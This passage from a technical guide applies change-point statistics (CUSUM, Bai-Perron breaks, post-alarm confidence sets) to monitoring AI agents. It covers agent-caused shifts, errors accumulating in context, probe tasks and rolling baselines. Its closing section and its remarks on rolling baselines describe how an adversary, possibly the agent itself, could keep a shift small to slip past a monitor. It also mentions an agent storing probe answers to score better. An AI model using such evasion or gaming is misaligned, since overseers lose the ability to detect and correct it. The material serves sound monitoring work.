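*Bias of Estimator of Change Point Detected by a CUSUM Procedure* (Wu, 2004) measured the typical error by simulating 1,000 charts for each setting. With an allowance of 0.5, a threshold of 10 and a shift of one standard deviation, the sum's last zero before the alarm was 3.1 observations away from the true change on average, and it was early about as often as late. With a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, the average error fell to 2.1 observations, but the estimate was usually too early. A large shift raises the sum above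 zero immediately, so most of the remaining error comes from charts whose sum was already above zero when the change occurred.

For a chart designed for the actual shift of $\delta$ standard deviations, Wu's approximation for the average error is $3/\delta^2 - 1/8$ observations, so halving the shift roughly quadruples the error. The approximation assumes a high threshold, so it is only a rough guide for the fund manager's chart. It gives an average error of 144 months there, longer than the 84 months between false alarms. An investor can use that chart to decide which managers to examine, but not to find out when a manager's skill disappeared.

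The usual alternative makes no assumption about the size of the shift. The analyst computes the average failure rate since each possible date and keeps the date that makes the data most likely. Emura and Ho (2016), in *A decision theoretic approach to change point estimation*, compared the two estimates on simulated batches of 50 items with a baseline failure rate of 10%. They designed the chart for a rise to 13% and set its ARL at 370 batches. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in batches.

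| Failure rate after the change | Last zero | Maximum likelihood with unknown size |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 76 | 78 |
| 13% | 7.8 | 15.1 |
| 20% | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 5.2 | 0.7 |

The CUSUM's last zero before the alarm is the better estimate of when the change happened if the operator guessed the size of the shift correctly. The other estimate is better if the shift is much larger than she expected, but neither can date a rise to 11%.

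On real data from a jewellery maker, the two estimates of the last normal batch were 43 and 50. Their weighted average was 49, with a 95% interval from 41 to 53. Emura and Ho computed the baseline from all 54 batches, including the bad ones. This makes the baseline too high and probably makes both estimates later.

### A set of possible dates

A single estimated date doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, describe how to compute a set of plausible dates for the change once any detector has raised an alarm. They test every date $t$ before the alarm and reject it if there is strong enough evidence that the observations just before $t$ had already changed, or that those just after $t$ were still normal. The remaining dates form the confidence set.

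The less likely the detector was to raise no alarm until $t$ if nothing was wrong, the more evidence the method requires before it rejects $t$ as the date of the change. The operator can estimate that probability of no alarm by running her detector on simulated normal data.

With $T$ as the true change-point, $\tau$ as the time of the alarm and $C$ as the confidence set, the guarantee is

$$\mathbb{P}(T \in C \mid \tau \ge T) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

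The guarantee covers only alarms that come at or after the change. Saha and Ramdas proved that no set of past dates can avoid this limit if the detector has a finite average run length (ARL), because after a false alarm every date in the record is wrong.

For a shift of one standard deviation with known distributions, their 90% sets contained 9 to 12 dates on average, close to the detection delay of 13 observations. Wu's 2007 method, which applies only to CUSUM, is also designed for 90% coverage, but its sets contained the true date in only 77% to 84% of their simulations.

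*Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) uses ranks instead of known distributions, as conformal test martingales do. The observations before the change must be exchangeable, and so must those after it. In a stream of images that switched from handwritten threes to handwritten sevens at image 400, the 90% confidence set ran from 395 to 400. When 20% of the images on each side of the change were of the other digit, the set ran from 396 to 407.

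Sometimes the operator needs only the earliest plausible date. In another test, the stream switched from white wines to red at observation 400, and the 90% lower bound on the change point was 387. A bottler could have released the first 386 wines and held back only 13 good ones. The refund operator could use the same kind of bound to decide how far back to recheck payments.

### Searching for several breaks

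A year's log may contain several changes. Bai and Perron's method dates them together in a complete record. It fits a regression with $m$ unknown breaks, and therefore $m+1$ segments:

$$y_t = x_t'\beta + z_t'\delta_j + u_t, \qquad t = T_{j-1}+1, \dots, T_j, \qquad j = 1, \dots, m+1.$$

Here $y_t$ is the measurement, $u_t$ is the error and $T_1, \dots, T_m$ are the break dates, with $T_0 = 0$ and $T_{m+1} = T$, the length of the record. The coefficients $\beta$ stay the same, while $\delta_j$ changes from segment to segment. For an agent's daily failure rate, $z_t$ can be 1, so that $\delta_j$ is the mean of segment $j$. The regressors $x_t$ can include day-of-the-week effects that the analyst believes are stable.

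For any choice of dates, ordinary least squares gives the coefficients and the sum of squared errors. The estimated break dates are those with the smallest sum:

$$(\hat T_1, \dots, \hat T_m) = \arg\min_{T_1, \dots, T_m} \sum_{j=1}^{m+1} \sum_{t=T_{j-1}+1}^{T_j} \left(y_t - x_t'\hat\beta - z_t'\hat\delta_j\right)^2.$$

Trying every combination soon becomes impossible. A year of daily data has about 52 billion possible sets of five break dates. But all of them are built from the same 66,795 segments, because a segment is fixed by its first and last day. If all coefficients may change, the analyst can compute the squared error $D(s+1, t)$ of each segment once and then use *dynamic programming*, which builds the best solution from the best solutions to smaller problems:

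$$C_m(t) = \min_{s}\left[C_{m-1}(s) + D(s+1, t)\right].$$

The best way to divide the first $t$ days with $m$ breaks is thus, for some earlier day $s$, the best way to divide the first $s$ days with $m-1$ breaks, plus one last segment. According to Casini and Perron, searching for more than two breaks takes barely more time than searching for two. When some coefficients stay fixed, the analyst repeats the search a few times, updating $\beta$ between searches.

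The analyst also sets a minimum segment length, often 15% of the record. Without it, the search could treat a single odd day as its own segment, because one day always fits its own mean perfectly. In a year of data, a 15% minimum is about 55 days, which allows at most five breaks.

### Ten values worked through

Take the series 2, 2, 3, 1, 2, 6, 5, 7, 6, 6. Its mean is 4, and the squared error around that mean is 44. With a break after the fifth value, the two means are 2 and 6, and the squared error falls to 4. To test whether such a fall could be chance, the analyst computes an F statistic for each possible date,

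$$F = \frac{(SSR_0 - SSR_1)/q}{SSR_1/(T - 2q)},$$

where $SSR_0$ and $SSR_1$ are the squared errors without and with the break, and $q$ is the number of coefficients that change, here one.

| Break after value | Squared error | F |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 17.3 | 12.3 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 80 |
| 6 | 17.3 | 12.3 |
| 7 | 20.7 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 34.0 | 2.4 |

The *sup F* statistic is the largest of these, 40/0.5 = 80. Its critical value is higher than an ordinary F statistic's because the analyst chose the date with the largest F. For one changing mean and a minimum segment of 15%, Bai and Perron's 5% critical value is 8.58.

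The result is far above the critical value, but that value comes from a theory that assumes very long records. With ten values, the noise estimate has only eight degrees of freedom, so large F statistics occur by chance more often than the theory predicts. Even for a single date fixed beforehand, the 5% critical value is 5.32 with ten values, compared with 3.84 for very long records. Taken literally, the theory puts the probability of an F of at least 80 below one in $10^{15}$.

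Shuffling the series gives a more believable figure. Of the 252 ways to place the five low values among ten positions, only two produce an F as large as 80, those with all five first or all five last. The probability is therefore 2/252, or 0.8%, which is good evidence of a break but far weaker than one in $10^{15}$ would be.

To choose the number of breaks, the analyst can test $m$ breaks against $m+1$. She searches each segment for one more break, keeps the one that reduces the squared error most, and stops when the reduction is no longer significant. The critical value rises with the number of segments searched, from 8.58 for the first break to 10.13 for the second. In the example, the best second break reduces the squared error only from 4 to 3.17. This gives an F of about 2, which is below 10.13, so she stops at one break.

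The sequential test can stop too early. If a supplier releases a faulty model and withdraws it two months later, the record has two breaks but begins and ends at the same level, so a test for one break may find nothing. Casini and Perron recommend starting with a *double maximum test*, which takes the largest sup F statistic over a range of break counts, for example one to five.

An *information criterion* instead adds a penalty for each extra parameter. For a changing mean, one common version is

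$$\log\frac{SSR_m}{T} + (2m+1)\frac{\log T}{T},$$

which counts the $m+1$ means and the $m$ dates. It equals 1.71 with no break, −0.23 with one and 0.00 with two, so it also selects one break. In simulations that Casini and Perron cite, the sequential test estimated the number of breaks better than such criteria.

Bai also worked out confidence intervals for the dates. For a mean that shifts by $\delta$ with independent errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the 95% interval extends $\lfloor 11\sigma^2/\delta^2 \rfloor + 1$ observations to either side of the estimated date. In the example, it runs from the fourth value to the sixth. For a shift of one standard deviation, it extends 12 observations to either side. A longer record doesn't narrow it, because days far from the break help to estimate the two means but not the date.

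### Dated breaks in markets

In *Early-Warning Signals of Political Risk in Stablecoin Markets*, Mukhia, Sharma and colleagues (2025) applied Bai and Perron's method to data from March 2024 to February 2025 on two digital currencies pegged to the dollar. They separated 50.6 million transfers between ordinary accounts, which they count as human, from 24.4 million between automated contracts. The daily volume of human transfers shifted on November 3, two days before the US presidential election. Trading volume on exchanges shifted on election day, and the volume of automated transfers shifted in January 2025. The researchers conclude that human transfers gave an early warning.

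That conclusion depends on a two-day difference. Under Bai's formula, the interval would exclude November 5 only if the shift were more than 3.3 standard deviations of the daily noise, and it would have to be larger still if the noise is correlated. The January break is even harder to connect with the election, because many other causes could have arisen in the two months between them.

*Detecting Structural breakpoints in natural gas and electricity wholesale prices* (Papaioannou, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2024) examines ten European electricity markets and two gas markets from January 2020 to mid-2023. It uses a Bayesian method that averages over many models with different breaks, because the choice of a single best model can change the dates. In most of the markets, the strongest break came before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, close to earlier events on the study's list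 of events. An analyst who assumed that the invasion caused the break and tested only that date would have missed this. But if the list is long, some event on it will be close to almost any break.

### Where the dates go wrong

Bai and Perron's method is not a substitute for an alarm rule. An operator who reran it every morning would eventually find a break that isn't there, as with any repeated one-off test, and she would find real breaks late. After a prompt alarm, the change is too close to the end of the record for the method to date it correctly, because each segment must have a minimum length. On day 67, a minimum of 15% of the record is ten days, so the last segment can start no later than day 58, three days before the fault began. The operator can lower the minimum, but a short last segment makes the test less reliable. Until more data arrive, the CUSUM's last zero or a confidence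 set designed for use after an alarm is a better way to date the change.

The method also assumes that the mean changes abruptly. If an agent's failure rate climbs steadily from 2% to 3% over a month, a model with one break puts the date near the middle of the climb, even though nothing in particular happened then. A model with more breaks fits the climb as a series of steps. Emura and Ho mention an extension of maximum-likelihood dating to changes that build up in one direction, which suits a gradual climb better.

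Dependence between observations can make a test report a break where none exists. When neighbouring observations have a correlation of 0.5, F statistics are about three times too large, and a sup F test that ignored this would report a break more than half the time in a long stream without any change. The usual correction helps, but Casini and Perron warn that the test can still reject too often when the correlation is strong. *Partial Sum Processes of Residual-Based and Wald-type Break-Point Statistics* (Katsouris, 2022) also reports wrong rejection rates in simulated regressions on variables that wander without returning to a fixed level. An agent whose memory keeps growing may produce measurements of this kind.

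Small breaks in noisy data are hard to detect. If the fund manager loses all skill halfway through the record, an investor would need well over a century of monthly returns to expect the sup F statistic to exceed 8.58.

Even when the test detects a small break, the estimated date may be badly wrong. *Estimation of a Structural Break Point* (2018) reports that the least-squares date then has a distribution with three peaks, one at the true date and one at each end of the record. Jiang, Wang and Yu (2016) derive this shape exactly for a continuous-time model and conclude that the estimate is seriously biased. Bai's intervals are also too short for small breaks. Elliott and Müller's intervals contain the true date about as often as they should, but Casini and Perron note that they sometimes cover the whole record, even when the break is large.

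### An alarm is not a random sample

The chart raises an alarm when the latest data look unusual. An ordinary break test run on the same data after the alarm therefore confirms false alarms along with real ones.

If the baseline record is long and the search includes the latest observations, every alarm from a one-sided CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ produces an F above the critical value of 8.58, even when nothing has changed. When the alarm comes $n$ observations after the last zero, the standardised values since then add up to at least $5 + 0.5n$, so their average is at least $(5 + 0.5n)/\sqrt{n}$ standard errors above the baseline. This bound is smallest at $n = 10$, where it is 3.16, corresponding to an F of 10.

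The same selection exaggerates small changes. In Emura and Ho's simulations, when the rate rose from 10% to 11%, the average estimate after the alarm was 15.4%, because data at the 11% rate had to look worse than usual to set off the chart. An operator who used this estimate to judge the urgency of a repair would overstate the increase more than fivefold. *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection* notes that later analyses often rely more on the size of a shift than on its exact location.

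Saha and Ramdas point out that dating methods for complete records assume a sample size fixed in advance. Here the sample ends when the alarm sounds, so the methods' guarantees no longer hold.

New data can confirm whether the change is real. If the refund agent's failure rate is really 3%, the next 3,500 calls should contain about 105 failures instead of 70, a difference of more than four standard errors. If a week is too long to wait, she can run test requests in the meantime.

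### From a date to a release

The operator can compare the estimated date with a list of everything that changed: model versions, prompts, tools, documents added and the agent's memory. The list should also include updates to the judge, which can shift scores even when the agent stays the same. She should compile the list before she looks at the estimated date, or she will search hardest around that date and find something there.

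If the team changed something within the estimated interval, that by itself is weak evidence that the change caused the shift. For the refund agent's daily failures, Bai's formula gives an interval of about five days on either side of the estimated date, or 11 days in all. If the team changes something twice a week, an interval that long will contain at least one change by chance about 96% of the time.

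A more sensitive measurement lets the operator date the change more precisely. If the new failures all come from one kind of request, whose failure rate rises from 2% to 12%, the interval for that group shrinks to about one day on either side. A three-day interval still contains an unrelated change 58% of the time, but the operator has far fewer possible causes to check. The interval is somewhat wider if she allows for the larger day-to-day variation after the change.

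She can also estimate a common break across several streams, which Casini and Perron report can be considerably more precise than dating each one alone. Which streams changed can also suggest the cause. If the mix of tool calls and the length of replies shifted on the same day as the failures, but the tools' response times did not, a new model is a more likely cause than a fault in the payment service.

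The list may also lack the real cause. The refund agent's supplier replaced the model without telling anyone, so the release notes for day 61 are empty, and the closest entry might be a harmless prompt edit on day 59. To check whether that edit caused the change, the operator can send the same requests through the agent with the old prompt and with the new one. If both versions fail equally often, the edit is not the cause.

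## When the agent causes the shift itself

An agent's own decisions determine much of what its operator measures next, whereas a small investor who monitors a fund has almost no effect on its returns. Large trading programs are closer to agents in this respect, and *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) names automated trading as prone to self-fulfilling feedback loops.

A *self-caused shift* is a change in the stream caused by the agent's own actions or earlier outputs. An agent may start to favour a different tool, which changes the mix of results. Its earlier replies also stay in its *context*, the text the model reads before each step, so old mistakes can lead to new ones. An operator who blocks a tool or retrains a model after an alarm also changes all later data.

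### More failures without a worse tool

Suppose an agent makes 500 tool calls a day. One of its tools reads scanned receipts and fails on 10% of calls, while the others fail on 2%. At first the agent sends 20% of its calls to the receipt reader, so the overall failure rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. Then it starts sending 40% of its calls there. The overall rate rises to 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%, or 26 failures a day instead of 18, though no tool's failure rate has changed.

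A CUSUM on the overall failure rate, designed to detect this shift and using the earlier threshold of 5.7, alarms after about four days. The operator can instead compare each call's outcome with the normal failure rate of the tool involved. If she designs that chart to detect a 50% rise in every tool's rate, its sum falls by an average of 1.9 a day before the agent changes its habits and 2.8 a day afterwards, so the change does not push the chart towards an alarm.

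The engineer who maintains the tools wants the second chart, because there is nothing to repair. Whoever is responsible for the service wants the first, because eight more calls fail every day. The extra failures may be worth it, for instance if reading more receipts catches more false claims, but a chart of failures can't show whether they are.

The safest choice is to run both charts and a third one on the reader's share of calls, since the log already holds the data for all three. Together they separate cases that the overall rate confuses:

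| What happened | Overall failure rate | Reader's failure rate | Other tools' failure rate | Reader's share of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the reader more | 3.6% → 5.2% | 10% | 2% | 20% → 40% |
| Every tool gets worse | 3.6% → 5.4% | 10% → 15% | 2% → 3% | 20% |
| The reader gets worse and the agent avoids it | 3.6% | 10% → 20% | 2% | 20% → 9% |

In the last row, the agent's own adjustment hides a real fault. The reader fails twice as often, but the overall failure rate does not change. A chart of the reader's failures alone still covers about 44 calls a day, which is enough to detect the doubling in about three days.

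Conditioning on the tool works because the agent's share of the probability cancels. Let $a_t$ be the agent's action, $x_t$ the result and $h_{t-1}$ everything that came before. The probability of the whole log is

$$\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1})\; p(x_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t),$$

where $\pi$ describes how the agent chooses and $p$ how its environment responds. If only $p$ changes, $\pi$ appears in both halves of the likelihood ratio and drops out, which leaves

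$$\ell_t = \log\frac{p_1(x_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)}{p_0(x_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)}.$$

This is Lai's version of CUSUM with conditional densities, so its guarantee on the average run length holds however the agent behaves, provided the operator knows $p_0$. The detection delay does depend on the agent's behavior, because a tool it never calls produces no evidence.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, have used the same idea. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) applies CUSUM to the sequence of states and actions that a decision rule generates. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a retrospective test of whether the environment's responses and rewards stayed the same.

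The operator may have to condition on more than the tool. If the agent starts sending the reader blurred receipts that it used to pass to staff, the reader's failure rate rises even though the reader is as good as before. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) calls this confounder drift, in which the observed association changes while the causal effect stays the same. The operator then has to condition on image quality too, if the log records it.

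### Testing against a permitted range

An operator never knows a tool's normal failure rate exactly, so a test against exactly 10% may eventually raise an alarm because her estimate is wrong. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) tests against a set of permitted distributions instead. For each history and action, the set contains every distribution of the next result that the operator considers normal. The monitor may place only bets that gain nothing on average under any of these distributions. This caps the probability that it ever raises a false alarm, even if the environment keeps changing within the permitted range.

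In one of their examples, an agent moves left or right along a line of cells. Each move should succeed 75% of the time, and the permitted range is 65% to 85%. Then a wind starts to blow, and moves to the right succeed 95% of the time while moves to the left succeed 55% of the time. If the agent moves equally often in both directions, its overall success rate is still 75%.

A bet on moves to the right can reveal the wind. The bet multiplies the monitor's wealth by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if it fails. At the most favourable permitted success rate, the average multiplier is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the bet is fair. With the wind, the average multiplier rises to 1.065, and the wealth reaches 20, the threshold for a 5% cap, after about 67 moves to the right.

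A monitor that recorded only whether each move succeeded would never detect the fault. Kurečka and colleagues tested their method on 925 monitoring problems in 23 environments and found that richer descriptions of the history greatly reduced the number of missed faults. The operator still has to guess which details will matter. The theory also requires a finite list of possible results, so she must first sort an agent's text into categories.

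The same method can monitor the agent's choices by predicting its next action. Suppose the operator can tolerate an overall failure rate of 6%. With a reader share of $s$, the rate is 2% + 8% × $s$, so she can permit any share up to 50%. The share may then rise from 20% to 40% without an alarm, but a lasting rise well above 50% will trigger one, however slowly it happens. This monitor would miss any harm that leaves the share within the permitted range, such as sending the reader the wrong receipts.

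### Predictions that change the outcome

Hospitals faced a version of this problem with models that predict a patient's risk. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) discusses a system that warns of septic shock. Doctors who see a high predicted risk are more likely to give antibiotics, which may prevent the shock. If they do, the prediction looks wrong because it led to effective treatment. Predictions that alter the outcomes they predict are called *performative*.

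Checking only untreated patients doesn't solve the problem, because that group changes as doctors come to trust the model. In a hypothetical ward of 100 patients, half have a 40% risk of shock without treatment and half have a 5% risk. If doctors treat a fifth of the high-risk patients and none of the others, about 21% of untreated patients go into shock. If they treat four-fifths of the high-risk patients, the figure falls to about 11%. A chart of that rate would raise an alarm even though no patient's untreated risk has changed, just as the chart of overall tool failures did.

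Feng and colleagues therefore monitor the outcome *given* the predicted risk. They proved that this is valid for untreated patients under either of two conditions. The first is that treatment depends only on the predicted risk and factors unrelated to the outcome. The second allows doctors to use information that the model lacks, provided the resulting difference between untreated patients and all patients with the same predicted risk stays constant over time. A constant difference cancels when the monitor compares later patients with earlier ones.

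The conditional CUSUM adds up the differences between actual outcomes and the outcomes the baseline predicts. It updates its baseline estimate as patients arrive, but compares each patient's outcome only with an estimate from earlier patients. In one simulation, doctors began to follow the model more closely after the 200th patient. An ordinary CUSUM on the misclassification rate gave far more false alarms than intended, while the conditional CUSUM stayed within its false-alarm limit. With a small baseline sample, however, the conditional CUSUM also exceeded its limit.

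Conditioning cannot replace missing data. When the model became inaccurate mainly for the highest-risk patients, the more doctors trusted it, the later the change was detected, because they left few of those patients untreated. A rival method that gives extra weight to the rare untreated patients never detected the change at the highest level of trust. When the model became as inaccurate for low-risk patients as for high-risk ones, trust made little difference. Similarly, an agent that abandons a failing tool leaves its operator with little data for detecting the failure.

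The researchers also replayed records from surgery patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea after an operation. They took the first 200 patients as the baseline and started the monitor in December 2019, with a 20% cap on false alarms. It alarmed in late 2020. By then the pandemic had changed who had surgery, the virus had affected patients' health, and the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The new drug practice could also have broken the condition that treatment depends only on predicted risk, so the alarm doesn't prove that the model had become less accurate.

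### Mistakes that stay in the context

An agent's own text can lower its later performance even when its tools and requests stay the same. Wang, An and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Cost of Failure*, using Alibaba's Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld. The model completed 40% of tasks when its history contained no failed actions, but only 7% when failed actions and error messages filled at least 40% of it. Task difficulty may explain most of that gap, since hard tasks lead to both more failed actions and more failed tasks.

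To isolate the effect of the agent's own errors, researchers paused the agent mid-task and inserted failed actions that left the simulated household unchanged. Three such failures lowered the success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points. Neutral text of the same length lowered it by almost 6 points, so about two-thirds of the loss came from the longer context and the rest from the errors.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gave models a simple running sum to maintain and edited their earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history held, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled long, error-free histories better, but earlier errors still made them less accurate. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

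Reasoning may help less when the agent has to build on its earlier output. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models revised the same code over eight turns, and in 40% to 73% of tasks the code stopped doing something it had once done correctly. A model specialised in reasoning did no better than an ordinary one of the same size. However, in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), at least one model kept nearly all of its accuracy when questions arrived in pieces.

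A temporary fault can therefore have a lasting effect. If the receipt reader fails for an hour and fills the agent's context with error messages, the agent may perform worse for the rest of the episode. An engineer who tests the reader after it recovers will find nothing wrong with it.

### A decline that starts before the baseline

Şenol followed this kind of decline over dialogues of 100 turns. Each turn reported new events, such as deliveries to several warehouses, and asked a question about the current state. A program computed the correct answer, and Şenol matched the difficulty of the questions to each model. Each model went through 30 dialogues in two versions, one with the full transcript, including the model's own earlier replies, and one with only the new turn and a correct summary of the state, written by the program.

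| Model | Transcript, turns 1–5 | Transcript, turns 6–20 | Transcript, turns 21–100 | Correct summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

With the transcript, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within about twenty turns. It also fell in dialogues that stayed easy throughout, so harder questions were not the cause. In those dialogues, accuracy after turn 20 was 0.10 to 0.14 with the transcript and 0.82 to 0.86 with the summary.

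An operator without the correct answers would have had little warning. Şenol computed a coherence score, which falls when consecutive steps of a reply contradict each other, and a stability score, which measures how similar several replies to the same prompt are. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08, coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47 and stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model can reason coherently from the wrong stock figure and do so the same way every time. The share of repeated answers that agreed fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but mostly after accuracy had already dropped.

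The change detectors did little better. For each model, difficulty stayed constant in 12 dialogues and changed at scheduled turns in the other 18. With the transcript, accuracy collapsed even when difficulty stayed constant, so for most detectors no threshold kept false alarms on accuracy to 5%. Detectors on the other scores caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes within 33 turns.

The summary removed the collapse and left only the scheduled changes. With rules developed on GPT-4o-mini, a CUSUM on average accuracy then detected 6 of 18 changes for Llama-3 and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3. This CUSUM could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. A later version, which used turns 1 to 30 as its baseline, detected 13 to 15 of the 18 changes for each model. It gave no false alarms on GPT-4o-mini, the model used to set its threshold, but gave false alarms in 3 of Llama-3's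 12 constant dialogues. A CUSUM on coherence detected only 5 to 8 changes per model, and it usually detected them later.

A single dialogue holds too little data to reveal any but a very large drop. This collapse was very large, but it began at the first turn, so a baseline from turns 1 to 30 would already contain it. Comparing turn 50 with turn 50 of earlier dialogues would not help either, because those had also collapsed. The operator needs a standard from outside the stream, such as a minimum acceptable accuracy.

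These results come from arithmetic and record-keeping tasks with exact answers, and from models that were far from the best of 2026. Even the hardest questions were too easy to test a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B. The summary simultaneously shortened the context, removed old replies and supplied a correct state, so the experiment can't show how much damage the models' own mistakes did.

A smaller experiment by Şenol comes closer to an answer. It spread each of 48 word problems over four to nine turns and removed only the model's own replies. Success rose from 69% to 90% for GPT-4o-mini and from 6% to 35% for Mistral-7B. With its replies left in, Mistral-7B had often kept asking for more information after receiving all of it. Llama-4 Scout rose from 85% to 96%, though that gain could be due to chance.

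### Fixed tests and clean copies

The agent cannot change a fixed set of test requests, such as the 50 questions that Helm and colleagues asked. If its results on such *probe tasks* get worse, the model, the tools or the memory must have changed. Probes also supply data about tools that the agent has stopped using. The operator should run the probes on a copy of the agent's memory, or the agent may store the answers and do better next time.

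Short probes in a fresh session would have missed Şenol's collapse because they would have tested the models only in their first few turns, where accuracy was about 0.6. To catch this kind of failure, some probes must be as long as real sessions.

A *comparison run* tests the live context directly by sending a request the agent has just handled to a copy with a clean context. A new model version or a harder request affects both, so a growing gap between them points to the agent's history. The operator doesn't need to know the correct answers. If the copy is right on 65% of turns and the live agent on 10%, their answers must differ on at least 55%. The two also disagree when nothing is wrong, so she should chart the disagreement against its normal level from early in the session.

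Şenol suggested comparing answers in this way but did not test it. A related measure tracked how often a copy without the old replies was ready to answer while the live model was not. It predicted failures only modestly and detected the problem after it had begun. Comparison runs may therefore reveal a fault without giving early warning.

The copy needs enough information to answer. Şenol's correct summary kept the prompt at turn 100 to a few hundred tokens, compared with tens of thousands for the full transcript, so running the copy this way can cost much less than the turn it checks. If the operator has no program to write the summary, they can often leave out most of the history. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that 36% of user turns in real conversations made sense on their own, and that one-sentence summaries of the model's earlier replies often preserved the quality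 of its answers. But if the agent writes the summary, its mistakes may pass into the copy.

A clean context also leaves the outside world unchanged. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentRewind* that early errors spread through both the context and the environment, and their system saves matching checkpoints of the two. If the refund agent has paid the wrong customer, a clean copy will find that payment in the database and may treat it as correct. A copy used to check for such errors must start from a checkpoint that includes the database and must not be able to issue real refunds.

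An operator can detect some self-caused shifts only by intervening. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* proposes a detector that tests whether a model's predictions are causing the drift, and warns that ordinary drift can hide the effect. The operator could choose the tool at random for 5% of calls, using only calls that either tool could handle. The agent's preferences cannot affect the choice of tool in that sample, but it would contain only 25 calls a day.

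### When the response changes the data

Suppose the operator responds to an alarm about the receipt reader by blocking the reader. The agent now uses only tools that fail 2% of the time, but the chart of the overall failure rate still has a baseline of 3.6%. If those tools later deteriorate to 3%, the rate is 50% higher than it should be but still below the old baseline, so the chart will almost never alarm. The chart by tool keeps working, because blocking one tool does not change what is normal for the others. However, it can't show when the reader is fit to use again. Finding that out requires probes.

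Other responses invalidate more of the record. Xie notes that after an alarm the operator may have to suspend the old calibration guarantees and rebuild them under the new conditions. Until they are rebuilt, the operator has no valid threshold for the repaired agent.

An automatic response to a shift can take effect before the alarm and delay it. When Feng and colleagues continually retrained a model on recent patients, it adapted to small shifts quickly enough to delay the alarm for a long time, but it adapted to large shifts too slowly to make much difference. They describe retraining and monitoring as competing with each other. The delay is welcome if retraining has restored the model's accuracy. On the nausea data, they detected no loss of calibration in a continually retrained model. Its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.59, which is still not far above chance.

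In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, an earlier version of this work, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) add that the operator must keep retraining data separate from monitoring data. The same applies to an agent that learns from feedback. If it learns from the same cases used to check its work, its score on those cases may improve while its other work does not.

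### Drift that the baseline absorbs

A *rolling baseline*, estimated from the most recent observations, helps avoid false alarms when an agent learns. In simulations by Helm and colleagues, the answers to some questions changed over time. Agents that never replaced old memories did not drift, but their accuracy on those questions fell to about 20%, no better than guessing. Agents that updated their memories were much more accurate, but they drifted outside the fixed limits, triggering false alarms. A baseline estimated from the latest 200 time points tracked this drift and largely avoided the alarms.

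The rolling baseline also limits how long a real change remains detectable. Helm and colleagues proved that, for independent observations, a lasting shift can raise the alarm rate only until the window contains only shifted data. After that, the new level is the baseline. A CUSUM with a rolling baseline retains the evidence accumulated before then, but the shift adds no more.

If the change is slow enough, a CUSUM with a rolling baseline may accumulate almost no evidence of it. Suppose the agent takes a year to move from 20% to 40% use of the receipt reader, and the overall failure rate climbs steadily from 3.6% to 5.2%. If the baseline is the average of the last 60 days, the current rate is never more than about 0.13 percentage points above it. That is 0.16 standard deviations of the daily rate, well below the usual allowance of half a standard deviation, so the sum tends to fall back to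 zero. With a fixed baseline and a threshold of 8, the same CUSUM would alarm within about five months. Dubey's telemetry monitor missed slow goal drift for a similar reason.

The other repairs can fail in the same way if the operator keeps updating the reference they compare the agent against. A clean copy gives no warning if it starts each week from the agent's latest memory, and a permitted range gives none if she widens it whenever the agent nears its limits. She can let the rolling chart follow the agent from day to day, but she should also keep a fixed outer limit and move it only after someone has checked the agent's work.

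## When an adversary causes the shift

An adversary, unlike an agent that merely drifts, has a reason to stay inside the operator's limits. The adversary might be an outsider who plants text in documents the agent reads, an employee who can edit the agent's memory, or the agent itself, if it pursues something its operator would forbid.

Lorden's delay formula, $\log\gamma/I$, holds when the distribution after the change is fixed, but an adversary can choose that distribution after the operator sets the false-alarm limit. Ramtin and colleagues proved that if the adversary makes the shift smaller as the limit tightens, the delay can grow in proportion to the average run length (ARL) instead of its logarithm.

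Exact formulas exist for a CUSUM that watches a normal stream continuously instead of at separate steps. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, use them in this form:

$$\text{ARL} = \frac{2}{s^2}\left(e^h - h - 1\right), \qquad \text{delay} = \frac{2}{s^2}\left(e^{-h} + h - 1\right).$$

Here $s$ is the shift in standard deviations, $h$ is the threshold on the sum of log-likelihood ratios, and the operator has tuned the CUSUM to exactly $s$. These are Siegmund's formulas without the correction for overshoot. Solving the first equation for $h$ and substituting it into the second gives the delay for a given ARL. With an ARL of 10,000 and a shift of 0.1, $e^h - h - 1$ equals 50, so $h$ is 4.01 and the delay is about 605 observations.

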